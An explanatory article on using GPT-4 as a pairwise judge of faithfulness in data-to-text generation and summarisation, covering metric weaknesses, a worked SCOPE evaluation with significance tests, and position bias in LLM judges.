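# Using GPT-4 to judge which of two texts is more faithful to its source

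## What faithfulness means and why a language model is asked to judge it

Data-to-text generation means writing sentences that express structured data, such as the cells of a table or a list of key-value pairs. A program might turn temperature readings into a weather forecast, or a restaurant's database entry into a short description. *DCU-ADAPT-modPB at the GEM'24 Data-to-Text Task* (Huidrom, Osuji and colleagues, 2025) lists journalism, health reporting and business intelligence among its uses. Summarisation means shortening a document while keeping its main content. Both tasks start from a source, the table or document that the new text has to report. A system can fail at either task by producing fluent text that contains something that did not come from the source.

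A text is faithful to its source if a reader could infer everything in it from that source. Since 2023, many researchers have measured faithfulness by giving a strong language model the source and two texts and asking which text is more faithful. A language model that evaluates another system's text this way is called a judge. For the first two years, the usual judge was GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

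### Faithful and factual

Factuality is different from faithfulness. A text is factual if what it states is true of the world, whether or not the source contains it. Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) illustrate the difference with a patient record in *SCOPE*, a paper on training models to write more faithfully. The record describes a 45-year-old man with a persistent cough and a diagnosis of pneumonia, and it lists his treatment only as "antibiotics". One candidate sentence describes a 21-year-old woman with a migraine and is neither faithful nor factual. Another reads "45 y.o. male with a cough due to pneumonia is given amoxicillin". Duong and colleagues label this sentence factual because amoxicillin is an antibiotic that doctors commonly prescribe for pneumonia, but it is unfaithful because the record does not name the drug. Replacing "amoxicillin" with "antibiotics" makes the sentence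 both faithful and factual.

The label "factual" is a little too strong here, because the record doesn't show whether this patient got amoxicillin or something else. A nurse who relied on the sentence would be relying on a guess, which is a good reason to care about faithfulness in medicine even when the guess is likely to be right.

A text can also be faithful to its source and still be false. The GEM shared task, a public competition for data-to-text systems, included counterfactual inputs, in which facts had been altered. To be faithful to those inputs, a system has to state things that are untrue. Whoever judges the output, person or machine, therefore has to ignore outside knowledge.

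### Contradictions, additions and omissions

The two main kinds of unfaithful content, which researchers often call hallucination, are claims that contradict the source and claims that can't be checked against it. Kasner and Dušek (2024), in *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks*, give the example of a Nokia phone whose data entry lists a display of 320 by 240 pixels. A description that gives the display as 320 by 320 contradicts the data, while one that says the phone was "produced in Finland" adds a claim that may be true but isn't in the data.

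Both kinds were common in texts written by the models of that period. Kasner and Dušek had people annotate texts from three small open models, Llama 2, Mistral and Zephyr. Depending on the model, the annotators found a contradiction in 47 to 54% of the texts and an uncheckable addition in 42 to 57%. The ratio between them depended heavily on the source. For simple entries from the knowledge base Wikidata, additions outnumbered contradictions about nine to one.

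An older pair of terms makes nearly the same distinction. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) calls a hallucination intrinsic if it misuses material from the document and extrinsic if it brings in material from elsewhere. Intrinsic errors include slightly more than contradictions. One of the paper's examples is a summary that calls the politician Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor" when the article mentions both Khan and the office but does not confirm that he ever held it.

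Researchers disagree about how strictly to treat true additions. Maynez and colleagues, who noted this lack of consensus, accept them when they improve the summary. Their annotators checked one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles and found unsupported content in more than 70% of the summaries from each of four systems. They also found it in 77% of the summaries written by the BBC's own journalists, who know things about a story that the article leaves out. However, more than 90% of the systems' extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. Duong and colleagues take the strict view and count any addition against a text. This view is easier to apply, but it would count against about three quarters of the journalists' summaries.

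Omission is a separate question from faithfulness. The faithful sentence about the patient drops the word "persistent", but Duong and colleagues still count it as faithful because nothing in it goes beyond the record. A summary has to leave things out, but in data-to-text generation, whether an omission is an error depends on the task. Dušek and Kasner (2020), in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, treat a missing fact as an error when the system must express every fact in the input. When the system may choose among the facts, they advise checking only for hallucinations, or checking for omissions only among the chosen facts.

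A system can be better than another at avoiding additions but worse at avoiding omissions. In the GEM competition, human raters gave each text separate scores from 1 to 7 for the absence of additions and the absence of omissions. The system that Huidrom and colleagues entered scored slightly higher than the language-model baseline for avoiding additions (5.62 against 5.52) and slightly lower for avoiding omissions (5.33 against 5.41). These small gaps are consistent with the system's design, which restricted the language model to content that an earlier step had selected. A system judged only on faithfulness can score well through this sort of caution. Maynez and colleagues point out that the first sentence of any document always follows from the document, so a system that only copied that sentence would never be unfaithful.

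### Why word overlap misses the errors

Before language models could act as judges, researchers scored a generated text by comparing it with a reference, a text that a person had written for the same source. BLEU, the usual metric for data-to-text generation, and ROUGE, the usual one for summarisation, count the words and word sequences that the generated text shares with the reference.

In the patient record example, if the correct sentence is the reference, the amoxicillin sentence matches it in 11 of 12 words. A faithful rewording, "Treatment for the man, 45, who has pneumonia and keeps coughing, is antibiotics", matches it in only 4 of 13. Word overlap scores the unfaithful sentence much higher because the one word that makes it unfaithful counts no more than "with" or "to".

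Real systems produced worse cases. In the study by Maynez and colleagues, one system summarized an article about the Conservative politician Zac Goldsmith winning his party's nomination for mayor of London. It wrote that "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" had become mayor. This summary scored 45.7 on ROUGE-1, which counts matching single words, while the best system in the study averaged 38.4. Across all the summaries, the rank correlation between ROUGE-1 and human labels of faithfulness was 0.197, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. The correlation was 0.162 for ROUGE-L, which measures the longest shared sequence of words.

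If a reference contains details that are missing from the source, a system scores higher on overlap by inventing the same details. *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation* (Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues, 2019) varied the number of references that went beyond their tables, and BLEU's agreement with human judgments varied a lot with it. The paper's own metric, PARENT, compares the text with the table as well as the reference. Its agreement with human judgments stayed high throughout, although it still works by matching words.

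### What entailment-based metrics compute

A more direct approach is to check whether the source entails the text, meaning that the text follows from it. Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one passage (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. Models trained for this task output a probability for each of the three answers. In the study by Maynez and colleagues, a score from such a model had a moderate correlation of 0.431 with human faithfulness labels, more than twice the figure for ROUGE-1.

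The NLI score of Dušek and Kasner adapts the idea to structured data. A template first turns each fact in the data into a short sentence. The NLI model then runs in both directions. With the generated text as premise and each fact in turn as hypothesis, it looks for omissions. With all the facts together as premise and the text as hypothesis, it looks for hallucinations. The final score is the lowest of all the entailment probabilities:

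score = min { P(text entails fact 1), …, P(text entails fact n), P(all facts entail text) }

Duong and colleagues give an example with two facts, that Blue Spice is a pub and that it is in the riverside area. The text is "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area." The probability that the text entails the pub fact is 0.04, the probability that it entails the riverside fact is 0.97, and the probability that the facts entail the text is 0.11. The score is the lowest of these, 0.04. The invented remark about children produced the 0.11, and the missing pub produced the 0.04, so in this case the score they use to measure faithfulness reflects an omission.

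For summaries, Duong and colleagues use AlignScore, which Wang, Kulkarni and Qi (2024) describe in *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency*. AlignScore splits the source into chunks of roughly 350 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the summary into sentences. A trained model scores every sentence against every chunk. AlignScore then averages the best score for each sentence. Because of this averaging, one complete fabrication in a ten-sentence summary can lower the result by at most a tenth.

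The underlying model is also unreliable on names and numbers, which many unfaithful texts get wrong. When Wang and colleagues changed "Marie Louise", the name of Napoleon's second wife, to "Mari Louze", the score fell only from 0.99 to 0.97. When they changed "2,000 ft" to "2000 ft" in another sentence, which means the same, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.02.

Metrics can move in opposite directions. When Duong and colleagues applied their training method to a Llama 2 model that summarises BBC articles, AlignScore rose from 56.3 to 65.1 (out of 100) while ROUGE-L fell from 34.9 to 27.6. They suggest that the model had moved away from the style of the references and towards the source. The known weaknesses of ROUGE make that plausible, but the two scores are not enough to confirm it, so someone has to read the texts.

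### Handing the reading to a language model

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, and people are not very consistent. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, add that it is hard to reproduce, because it is difficult to recruit the same raters again and those who do return have already seen the task. They proposed giving a language model the same instructions, samples and questions that human raters get. They tested this on 200 stories by people and 200 by GPT-2, an early language model, with three English teachers as the human raters. The two strongest models they tested, text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT, rated the human stories higher, as the teachers did. Two weaker models showed no clear preference.

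Around the same time, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) tested a similar approach on chatbot answers and gave the practice its name, "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another.

Zheng and colleagues also describe the main forms of judging. In pairwise comparison, the judge receives two texts and picks the better one or declares a tie. In pointwise scoring, which they call single answer grading, the judge receives one text and gives it a score or a label. Chiang and Lee had used pointwise scoring, with ratings from 1 to 5. Kasner and Dušek also used a pointwise method, in which GPT-4 lists the errors in a single text and labels each by type.

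Comparing two texts for faithfulness requires no reference text, because the judge can read the source itself. Pointwise scoring shares this advantage, but comparison also avoids a rating scale, which judges may use differently. When rating how enjoyable human-written stories were, text-davinci-003 gave an average of 3.99 out of 5, ChatGPT gave 2.44, and the teachers gave 3.78, although all of them rated the human stories above the machine-written ones. Zheng and colleagues likewise expected absolute scores to shift more than comparisons when the judge model changes, and warned that a judge scoring texts singly may miss subtle differences between them. The drawback of comparison is that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems; ten systems make 45 pairs.

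Using GPT-4 also reduces human work. Kasner and Dušek estimate that human annotation costs about ten times as much as GPT-4. Duong and colleagues asked people to compare 125 pairs of texts from one of their seven data sets, and used GPT-4 for comparisons on all seven.

The early evidence was weaker than its later use suggests. Chiang and Lee asked about grammar, cohesion, enjoyment and relevance, and Zheng and colleagues asked which chatbot answer people preferred, so neither asked about faithfulness. Duong and colleagues cite two works when they describe GPT-4 as an effective proxy for human evaluation, but one of them, Chiang and Lee's, did not include GPT-4 in its story experiment. Agreement was also much weaker on single items than on averages. The rank correlation between text-davinci-003's and the teachers' ratings of individual stories ranged from 0.12 to 0.43, depending on the quality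 being rated and who had written the stories. Zheng and colleagues had already found that swapping the order of the two answers could change GPT-4's choice.

### GPT-4 as a judge of its time

GPT-4 was the standard judge in 2023 and 2024, and many published results on faithfulness rely on its judgments. Newer models have since replaced it. Duong and colleagues, in a paper published in February 2025, used gpt-4-32k-0613, a June 2023 version that accepts long inputs. According to *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of retired models, that version went offline on 6 June 2025. The same list gave 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for the ordinary version from June 2023. Batista (2026), in *Fim de uma era*, reported that OpenAI switched off its older GPT-4 versions that day in the API, which other programs use to call its models. OpenAI had recommended GPT-4o as the replacement for the model Duong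 and colleagues used. The last GPT-4o versions close on 14 January 2027, and OpenAI now directs their users to a GPT-6 model.

Kasner and Dušek had warned that a metric built on a closed model might not be reproducible. Chiang and Lee complained that it is hard to bring back the same human raters, and the same is now true of GPT-4. Anyone checking one of these results today has to use a different judge, and any difference in the result may be due entirely to that change.

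## One GPT-4 comparison from start to finish

Duong and colleagues published their prompts, their results and two dozen pairs of sample texts for the GPT-4 evaluation of SCOPE, so a reader can follow one pair from the source table to the final percentages.

### The source and the two texts

The pair comes from ToTTo, a data set that Parikh, Wang and colleagues (2020) built from Wikipedia tables. Each item has a table, its titles and a few highlighted cells, and the task is to write one sentence describing those cells. The median table has 87 cells, and the median number of highlighted cells is three.

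Two models each write a sentence for every item. Both started as Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta. The baseline then went through ordinary fine-tuning, which means further training on ToTTo's tables and human-written sentences.

The other model was trained with SCOPE, which begins with the same fine-tuning but on only half of the examples. For the other half, a program generates corrupted sentences by randomly taking some of the words from the original Llama 2, which isn't given the table. The model then learns to prefer the human-written sentence to the corrupted one.

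In one ToTTo item, the page title is "United National Party" and the highlighted cells contain a candidate, Ranil Wickremesinghe, and a figure, 48.43%. The baseline wrote that he "won the presidential election with 48.43% of the vote", although nothing in the cells shows who won. The SCOPE model wrote that he "received 48.43% of the vote".

### The call and the verdict

A program first randomly labels one sentence "Generation A" and the other "Generation B", so that if GPT-4 tends to pick A, it doesn't always favour the same system. The program then inserts the data and both sentences into a prompt for judging which sentence is more faithful, and sends the prompt to gpt-4-32k-0613. GPT-4 replies in JSON, a text format that programs can read easily, with a single field, "preferred_text", whose value is "A", "B" or "Tie".

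The program then matches GPT-4's letter to the system that produced the chosen sentence. An answer of "B" counts as a win for SCOPE if the SCOPE sentence was in slot B, and as a loss if the baseline sentence was there. In the Wickremesinghe example, GPT-4 chose the SCOPE sentence.

OpenAI charged $60 per million input tokens for this model, so a prompt of about 350 tokens, enough for a short source, cost around two cents. At that length, judging one system on all of ToTTo's test tables would cost roughly $160. News articles cost more because they make the prompt longer.

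The reply is a single letter and gives no reason for the choice. Duong and colleagues drew the sample texts at random from the pairs that SCOPE won. Some of these wins are easy to understand. In one pair, the data give a restaurant a cheap price range and a customer rating of 5 out of 5, but the baseline wrote that it had a high price range and a low rating.

Other wins are harder to explain. One ToTTo item gives the hurler Brian Corcoran's tally in the 1992 Cork Senior Hurling Championship. Both sentences call him the top scorer and give the right tally. The main difference is that the SCOPE sentence names the championship in full, while the baseline calls it "the championship". This looks like a tie by the prompt's definition of faithfulness. GPT-4 may have chosen the SCOPE sentence because it is more complete.

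GPT-4 may also have been unable to check the claim that Corcoran was the top scorer. The printed samples show only the page title and the highlighted cells. If GPT-4 received the same extract, it had no other players' tallies to compare with his. This would affect many items, because Parikh and colleagues found that 13 of 100 sampled sentences in ToTTo required a comparison across rows, columns or cells.

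A win doesn't mean the winning text is faithful, either. One BBC article in the samples reports that a footballer called Fischer is joining Middlesbrough, but never gives his first name. The baseline summary called him Nicklas Bendtner, who is a different footballer, and the SCOPE summary called him "Nicky Fischer". GPT-4 reasonably preferred the SCOPE summary, although the first name is invented.

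Some recent evaluations have the judge give more than a letter. In *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026), GPT-5.1 marks and labels the errors in each text, as GPT-4 did for Kasner and Dušek, so a reader can check each mark against the data.

### From verdicts to rates

The win rate is the number of wins divided by the number of pairs, and the tie and loss rates are calculated the same way. On ToTTo's 7,700 test tables, SCOPE had a win rate of 35.03% (2,697 wins), a tie rate of 47.26% (3,639 ties) and a loss rate of 17.71% (1,364 losses). Its win margin, the win rate minus the loss rate, was 17.32 percentage points.

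Duong and colleagues ran the same comparison for several older methods. Three of them leave the fine-tuned model unchanged and alter its decoding, the step in which a program picks each next token from the model's probabilities:

- Context-aware decoding (CAD) computes the probabilities with and without the source, and favours tokens that the source makes more likely.
- PMI decoding, named after pointwise mutual information, makes a similar correction, but only where the model is unsure of the next token.
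- Critic-driven decoding uses a separate classifier that estimates whether the source supports the text so far.

The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each method won, tied and lost against the baseline. E2E contains restaurant data, WebNLG contains facts from a knowledge graph, and FeTaQA contains questions about Wikipedia tables. The other two data sets are for summarisation: SAMSum contains chat conversations and XSum contains BBC articles.

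| Data set | SCOPE | CAD | PMI | Critic-driven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToTTo | 35.03 / 47.26 / 17.71 | 3.47 / 93.11 / 3.42 | 2.82 / 94.33 / 2.85 | 4.37 / 91.50 / 4.13 |
| E2E | 11.04 / 84.79 / 4.17 | 1.79 / 92.20 / 6.01 | 0.49 / 99.02 / 0.49 | 0.87 / 98.00 / 1.14 |
| WebNLG | 29.85 / 55.93 / 14.22 | 8.70 / 82.10 / 9.20 | 7.98 / 84.26 / 7.76 | 6.90 / 86.25 / 6.85 |
| FeTaQA | 29.96 / 45.53 / 24.51 | 7.59 / 86.78 / 5.62 | 5.90 / 86.01 / 8.10 | 5.85 / 89.49 / 4.67 |
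| SAMSum | 58.12 / 8.42 / 33.46 | 21.73 / 62.27 / 16.00 | 9.89 / 80.71 / 9.40 | 18.93 / 63.00 / 18.07 |
| XSum | 61.03 / 2.64 / 36.33 | 42.98 / 18.36 / 38.67 | 24.06 / 52.66 / 23.27 | 35.50 / 28.10 / 36.40 |

SCOPE won more often than it lost on every data set, by margins ranging from 5.45 points on FeTaQA to 24.70 on XSum. The decoding methods' margins ranged from −4.22 to 5.73 points, and most were within one point of zero. Even on XSum, GPT-4 preferred the baseline's summary to SCOPE's for more than a third of the articles.

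The win rate alone can be misleading because it depends on how often the judge declares a tie. On PubMed, a seventh data set made from medical articles, PMI decoding won 37.31% of its comparisons, a higher share than SCOPE won on ToTTo. But PMI also lost 36.39%, so its margin was less than one percentage point.

### Why the tie rate runs from under 3% to 99%

Much of the variation probably comes from how far each method changes the baseline's text. CAD has a strength setting, α, and multiplies the probability of each token by

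(probability with the source / probability without the source)^α

before rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the source makes a token ten times more likely. With α = 0.01, CAD multiplies its probability by about 1.02, which will rarely change the choice of word. With α = 0.4, it multiplies the probability by about 2.5.

Duong and colleagues chose the α that gave the best automatic faithfulness score on each data set. This was 0.01 for ToTTo, where CAD tied with the baseline on 93% of the tables, and 0.40 for XSum, where it tied on 18% of the articles. GPT-4 was probably comparing two identical sentences much of the time on ToTTo.

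The tie rate also varies between datasets at the same strength setting. CAD used α = 0.05 on both FeTaQA and SAMSum, but tied on 87% of FeTaQA examples and 62% of SAMSum examples. Summarizing a conversation leaves more choice about what to mention than answering a question about a table, so a small change in the probabilities may change the text more.

Ties are also common when the baseline is already accurate. SCOPE retrains the model instead of adjusting its decoding, but it still tied with the baseline on 85% of the E2E items. E2E's restaurant data are simple, and the baseline's NLI score on them was 92.6 out of 100. On ToTTo, the baseline scored 46.4, and SCOPE tied with it on 47% of the items.

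Duong and colleagues conclude from the high tie rates that the older methods failed to address the baseline's faithfulness problems. This is plausible for ToTTo, where the NLI score leaves a lot of room for improvement. It is less convincing for E2E, because a method cannot gain much on texts that are already mostly right. The tie rate doesn't distinguish between two identical texts, two different texts that are both faithful, and two texts with equally serious errors. A program could count the identical pairs without GPT-4, and a tie rate that excluded them would be easier to interpret.

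### What an even split can mean

On XSum, CAD and PMI had similar numbers of wins and losses, but far fewer ties than on the data-to-text sets. The low tie rates show that both methods changed many of the summaries, but not whether the changes affected faithfulness.

CAD may have removed errors from some summaries and introduced errors into about as many others. The two summaries may also have often been equally faithful, with GPT-4 picking one anyway for its wording or its position. Because the program assigned the positions at random, a judge that always answered "A" would give each system about half of the wins. The published rates are not enough to distinguish these explanations. Someone would have to read a sample of the pairs or judge them again in the opposite order.

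AlignScore, an automatic metric, gives a little support to the view that PMI made no overall difference. On XSum, PMI averaged 56.29 and the baseline 56.25. CAD scored 57.58, and its margin in GPT-4's verdicts was also larger (4.31 points, against 0.79 for PMI). These averages are evidence only about the overall effect, since many individual summaries could get better or worse without changing the average.

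### The significance test

If GPT-4 had no preference between the systems, SCOPE could still come out ahead by luck. Duong and colleagues check this with McNemar's test, which ignores ties and asks whether the remaining verdicts lean one way more than chance would explain. For SCOPE against the baseline, the formula needs only the wins and the losses:

χ² = (wins − losses)² / (wins + losses)

For ToTTo this gives

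χ² = (2,697 − 1,364)² / (2,697 + 1,364) = 1,333² / 4,061 ≈ 437.5

If wins and losses were equally likely, the probability of a χ² at least this large would be about 3.7 × 10⁻⁹⁷, which is the p-value the paper reports. The match suggests that each pair counted once, because two verdicts per pair at the same rates would double χ² to about 875.

The paper's p-value for SAMSum is harder to reproduce. The published rates correspond to 476 wins and 274 losses on 819 conversations, which give a p-value of about 1.6 × 10⁻¹³, but the paper reports 1.2 × 10⁻²⁵. Both values are small enough to make chance a very unlikely explanation, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion.

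A tiny p-value shows that GPT-4 consistently favoured SCOPE, but not that it was responding to faithfulness. A judge that simply preferred whichever sentence repeated more of the table would probably favour SCOPE too. On ToTTo, SCOPE scored 86.1 on PARENT recall, which measures how much of the table's content a text reproduces, and the baseline scored 80.6. With 7,700 tables, such a judge's p-value could also be extremely small. The Corcoran example suggests that GPT-4 sometimes judged this way.

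The test set is also large enough for a small lead to be statistically significant. With 4,061 verdicts that are not ties, a lead of 125, or 1.6 points over the whole test set, is enough to pass the usual threshold of p < 0.05. The significance test treats the judge, the prompt and the two trained models as fixed, so it does not show whether a different judge or a second training run would produce the same result.

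The same formula applies to the near-even results on XSum, which has roughly 11,000 test articles. CAD's margin gives a p-value below one in a million, so GPT-4 chose its summaries slightly but consistently more often. PMI's margin gives a p-value of about 0.2, so it could be due to chance.

GPT-4 never compared SCOPE directly with the older methods. To compare them, Duong and colleagues count the items on which SCOPE beat the baseline and the other method lost to it, and the items on which the reverse happened. They exclude any item on which either method tied with the baseline. PMI tied so often on ToTTo that its comparison with SCOPE can use at most about 440 of the 7,700 tables. The result still favours SCOPE, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶.

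On FeTaQA, none of these comparisons reached significance (p-values from 0.06 to 0.67), although SCOPE did beat the baseline (p ≈ 0.001). The test may be too strict here, since it leaves out every item on which SCOPE won and the older method tied.

### Winning by quoting

SCOPE's largest margin in the table was on XSum, the data set where its ROUGE-L score fell by more than seven points. Duong and colleagues observe that on this data set the SCOPE model invents less than the baseline but tends to quote parts of the article directly.

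One sample article is about Lee Johnson, manager of the football team Bristol City. In the baseline summary, he is "ashamed" of the team's poor form after a 2-0 defeat at Nottingham Forest. The article mentions the defeat but not the score. In the SCOPE summary, Johnson "hurts" to be "ashamed" of his side's "horrendous" recent run. All three quoted words come from the article, but the sentence barely makes sense.

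GPT-4 preferred the SCOPE summary, and AlignScore gave it 86.5 against 4.0 for the baseline. ROUGE-L ranked the baseline higher, with 42.1 against 21.9 for SCOPE. GPT-4's choice is defensible because the prompt asked only about faithfulness and the baseline summary had added a score. But a model can win this kind of comparison by copying from the source, and the win rate doesn't measure how copying affects the summary's quality. Someone choosing a summarisation system would need to measure readability separately.

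### The check against people

Duong and colleagues also asked people to compare SCOPE with the baseline on 125 ToTTo items. Five volunteers, all European and fluent in English, each received 25 different items. For each item, they saw the table and, in random order, the two sentences. They chose the more faithful sentence or a tie.

| Judge | Items | SCOPE wins | Ties | SCOPE losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
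| Human annotators | 125 | 40.0% | 44.8% | 15.2% |
| GPT-4 | 7,700 | 35.0% | 47.3% | 17.7% |

The people preferred SCOPE on 50 items and the baseline on 19. McNemar's formula gives this result a p-value of about 0.0002, which is good evidence on its own that SCOPE writes more faithful sentences on ToTTo. The similar percentages, which Duong and colleagues also cite as support for using GPT-4 as the judge, are weaker support for that than they seem.

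With only 125 items, the 95% confidence interval for the human win rate runs from about 31% to 49%. GPT-4's rate falls inside it, but so would many other rates.

Similar totals also don't mean that GPT-4 and the people gave the same verdicts on individual items. Suppose GPT-4 had the same rates on those 125 items as on the full test set. The two would then agree on about 38% of the items by chance if their verdicts were unrelated, and the totals would be compatible with any level of agreement up to about 95%. Duong and colleagues had both sets of verdicts for these items but reported only the totals, not how often the verdicts matched.

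The similar tie rates are also difficult to interpret because the annotators and GPT-4 had different rules for ties. The annotators were told to choose a tie whenever both sentences contained an error, even if one was much worse, while GPT-4 was prompted to choose a tie only when the texts were equally faithful. Under the annotators' rule, a comparison like the one between Nicklas Bendtner and "Nicky Fischer" would be a tie.

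Only one person saw each item, so the study also can't show how often people would agree with one another, which makes it hard to know how much agreement to expect from GPT-4. When Parikh and colleagues built ToTTo, they had three annotators work on every test example. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* runs a second judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, alongside GPT-5.1 and measures their agreement on individual examples and on whole systems. That check can't replace a human one, because two models may make the same mistakes.

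The human study covered only ToTTo, so Duong and colleagues have no human verdicts to compare with GPT-4's on XSum, where GPT-4 named a winner in more than 97% of SCOPE's comparisons.

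## How the order of the two texts changes the verdict

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour a text because of where it appears in the prompt. Duong and colleagues guarded against it by randomizing the order of the two texts. In early studies of GPT-4 on closely matched texts, swapping the order changed between a third and a half of the verdicts.

### Judging a pair in both orders

To measure position bias, researchers show the judge each pair twice. The first call puts text X first, labelled A, and text Y second, labelled B. The second call swaps the texts and leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged. A judge that responds only to the texts will pick the same text both times, so its answer will change from A to B or from B to A.

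| Verdict on X then Y | Verdict on Y then X | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | X wins in both orders |
| B | A | Y wins in both orders |
| Tie | Tie | Tie in both orders |
| A | A | Flip: the first slot wins twice |
| B | B | Flip: the second slot wins twice |
| Tie in one call | A or B in the other | A winner in one order only |

A preference for the first slot is called primacy and a preference for the second is called recency. The flip rate covers both:

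flip rate = (pairs with A twice + pairs with B twice) / all pairs

Some studies instead report consistency, the share of pairs in the first three rows of the table. If the judge can't declare a tie, consistency is 100% minus the flip rate. If it can declare a tie, some inconsistent pairs have a winner in one order and a tie in the other, so the flip rate understates how often the order changed the verdict.

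A high flip rate can come from random verdicts as well as from position bias. A judge that chose at random would flip on half of all pairs, picking the first text shown both times on a quarter of pairs and the second both times on another quarter. Position bias makes these two shares unequal. Repeating the same call without swapping the texts shows how often the verdict changes by chance.

Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, a statistical method for combining verdicts from people and models, describe the effect with two numbers. One, θ, is how strongly the judge prefers X for its content. The other, β, is the pull of the first slot, and it is negative if the second slot has the advantage. Leaving ties aside, the logarithm of the odds that the judge picks X over Y is

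2θ + 2β when X comes first, and 2θ − 2β when X comes second.

If GPT-4 sees the two texts in only one order, nobody can tell whether it chose text X for its content or its position. Testing both orders separates these effects if the two effects add together. Adding the strength of GPT-4's preference for X in each order cancels the effect of position, and subtracting one from the other cancels the effect of content.

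Under this formula, the same bias can matter a lot for one pair and hardly at all for another. With β = 0.5, the text in the first slot wins 73% of the time if the judge rates the content of both texts equally (θ = 0). If the judge strongly prefers X (θ = 2), X wins 99% of the time from the first slot and 95% from the second.

### The first findings on GPT-4

Wang, Li and colleagues (*Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, 2024, first circulated in 2023) had GPT-4 compare answers to 80 questions from ChatGPT and Vicuna-13B, a small open chatbot. GPT-4 saw both answers in one prompt and scored each from 1 to 10.

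Vicuna won on 41 of the 80 questions when its answers came first, but on only 19 when they came second. Swapping the order changed GPT-4's verdict on 37 questions, or 46.3%. The prompt included an instruction not to let the order affect the judgment.

ChatGPT was a worse judge than GPT-4, and it favoured the second answer rather than the first. Vicuna won 2.5% of the comparisons when its answers came first and 82.5% when the same answers came second. Swapping the order changed ChatGPT's verdict on 66 of the 80 questions.

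Zheng and colleagues made the test harder by using two answers from the same model. They called GPT-3.5 twice for each of 80 questions and had three judges compare each pair.

| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured the first slot | Favoured the second slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-4 was the most consistent of the three, but the order still changed its verdict on 28 questions. It favoured whichever text came first on 24 of them and whichever came second on four. Tossing a fair coin 28 times would produce a split at least that uneven about twice in 10,000 tries, so the preference for the first text is unlikely to be due to chance.

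All three judges declared a tie when the two answers were identical, so position bias affects only pairs that differ at least slightly. It should not have distorted the comparisons in which a decoding method left the baseline's sentence unchanged, which probably happened often on ToTTo.

Consistency also depended on the type of question. Verdicts were consistent on 86% of maths and coding questions, 78% of extraction questions (which ask for facts from a given text) and 42% of writing questions. Checking a summary against its source is more like extraction than like judging an essay, so faithfulness verdicts might be fairly stable.

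A verdict that stays the same when the texts are swapped can still be wrong. Zheng and colleagues point out that the judges gave confident verdicts on maths even when those verdicts were mistaken. They also found that adding three example judgments to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency from 65.0% to 77.5% but left its agreement with people about the same.

### Why close pairs flip more often

Both studies found much less position bias when one system was clearly better. Wang and colleagues also compared Vicuna with Alpaca-13B, a weaker chatbot. Vicuna won 92.5% of those comparisons in either order, and swapping the order changed GPT-4's verdict on only four of the 80 questions. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 67.5% of the pairs comparing GPT-3.5 with Claude-v1, and on 98.8% of those comparing GPT-3.5 with LLaMA-13B, which was not trained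 as a chatbot.

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, looked for the same pattern on a larger scale, with nine judges, nearly 40 answering systems and about 80,000 evaluations. They found that consistency rose with the quality gap between the answers. To measure the gap, they used verdicts from several judges and computed an overall win rate:

win rate = (consistent wins + ½ × (consistent ties + inconsistent pairs)) / all pairs

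The quality gap is the distance between this win rate and 0.5, so part of its relation to consistency is built into the measure. If every verdict changed with the order, the win rate would be exactly 0.5 and the gap would be zero, however different the answers were. A large gap is possible only if many verdicts stay the same when the order changes.

Wang and colleagues had a similar problem when they sorted pairs by the difference between GPT-4's own scores. The comparisons with Alpaca and LLaMA are better evidence, because there are independent reasons to think those models were weaker.

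To check whether the changed verdicts were random, Shi and colleagues also gave each judge a small sample of prompts three times without changing anything. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 gave its most common verdict 97% of the time. When they swapped the order of the two answers, it chose the same answer on 81.5% of the pairs in one benchmark and 82.8% in the other. Chance variation is too small to explain that difference. Duong and colleagues used the long-input form of this model rather than the ordinary version tested here.

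The SCOPE comparison probably includes many close pairs, but with only one verdict per pair, its results can't show how many would have flipped.

### GPT-4 as a judge of faithfulness

The studies described so far tested judgements of which answer was better overall or, in one of the benchmarks, which software design was better. *Embrace Divergence for Richer Insights* (Huang, Laban and colleagues, 2023) measured GPT-4's position bias when it judges faithfulness. Its data set, DiverseSumm, has 245 news stories, each covered by ten articles from different outlets. GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and two small open models, Vicuna-7B and LongChat-7B, summarised the points on which the articles differed.

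GPT-4 then compared the summaries in pairs, with each pair shown in both orders. The prompt contained an article followed by the two summaries. GPT-4 had to write a short explanation, then choose the summary that was more factually consistent with the article or declare a tie. The prompt also included an instruction to avoid position bias.

| Question | Consistent | Favoured the first summary | Favoured the second summary |
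|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 61.94% | 1.32% | 13.27% |
| Coverage of the differing points | 60.10% | 1.63% | 17.55% |

On faithfulness, GPT-4 favoured the summary shown second ten times as often as the one shown first. Huang and colleagues report three percentages for faithfulness, which add up to only 76.5%, and don't explain the rest. The missing pairs may be those where GPT-4 picked a winner in one order and called a tie in the other. If so, GPT-4 reversed its choice on about 15% of the pairs, and the order affected its verdict on 38% in total.

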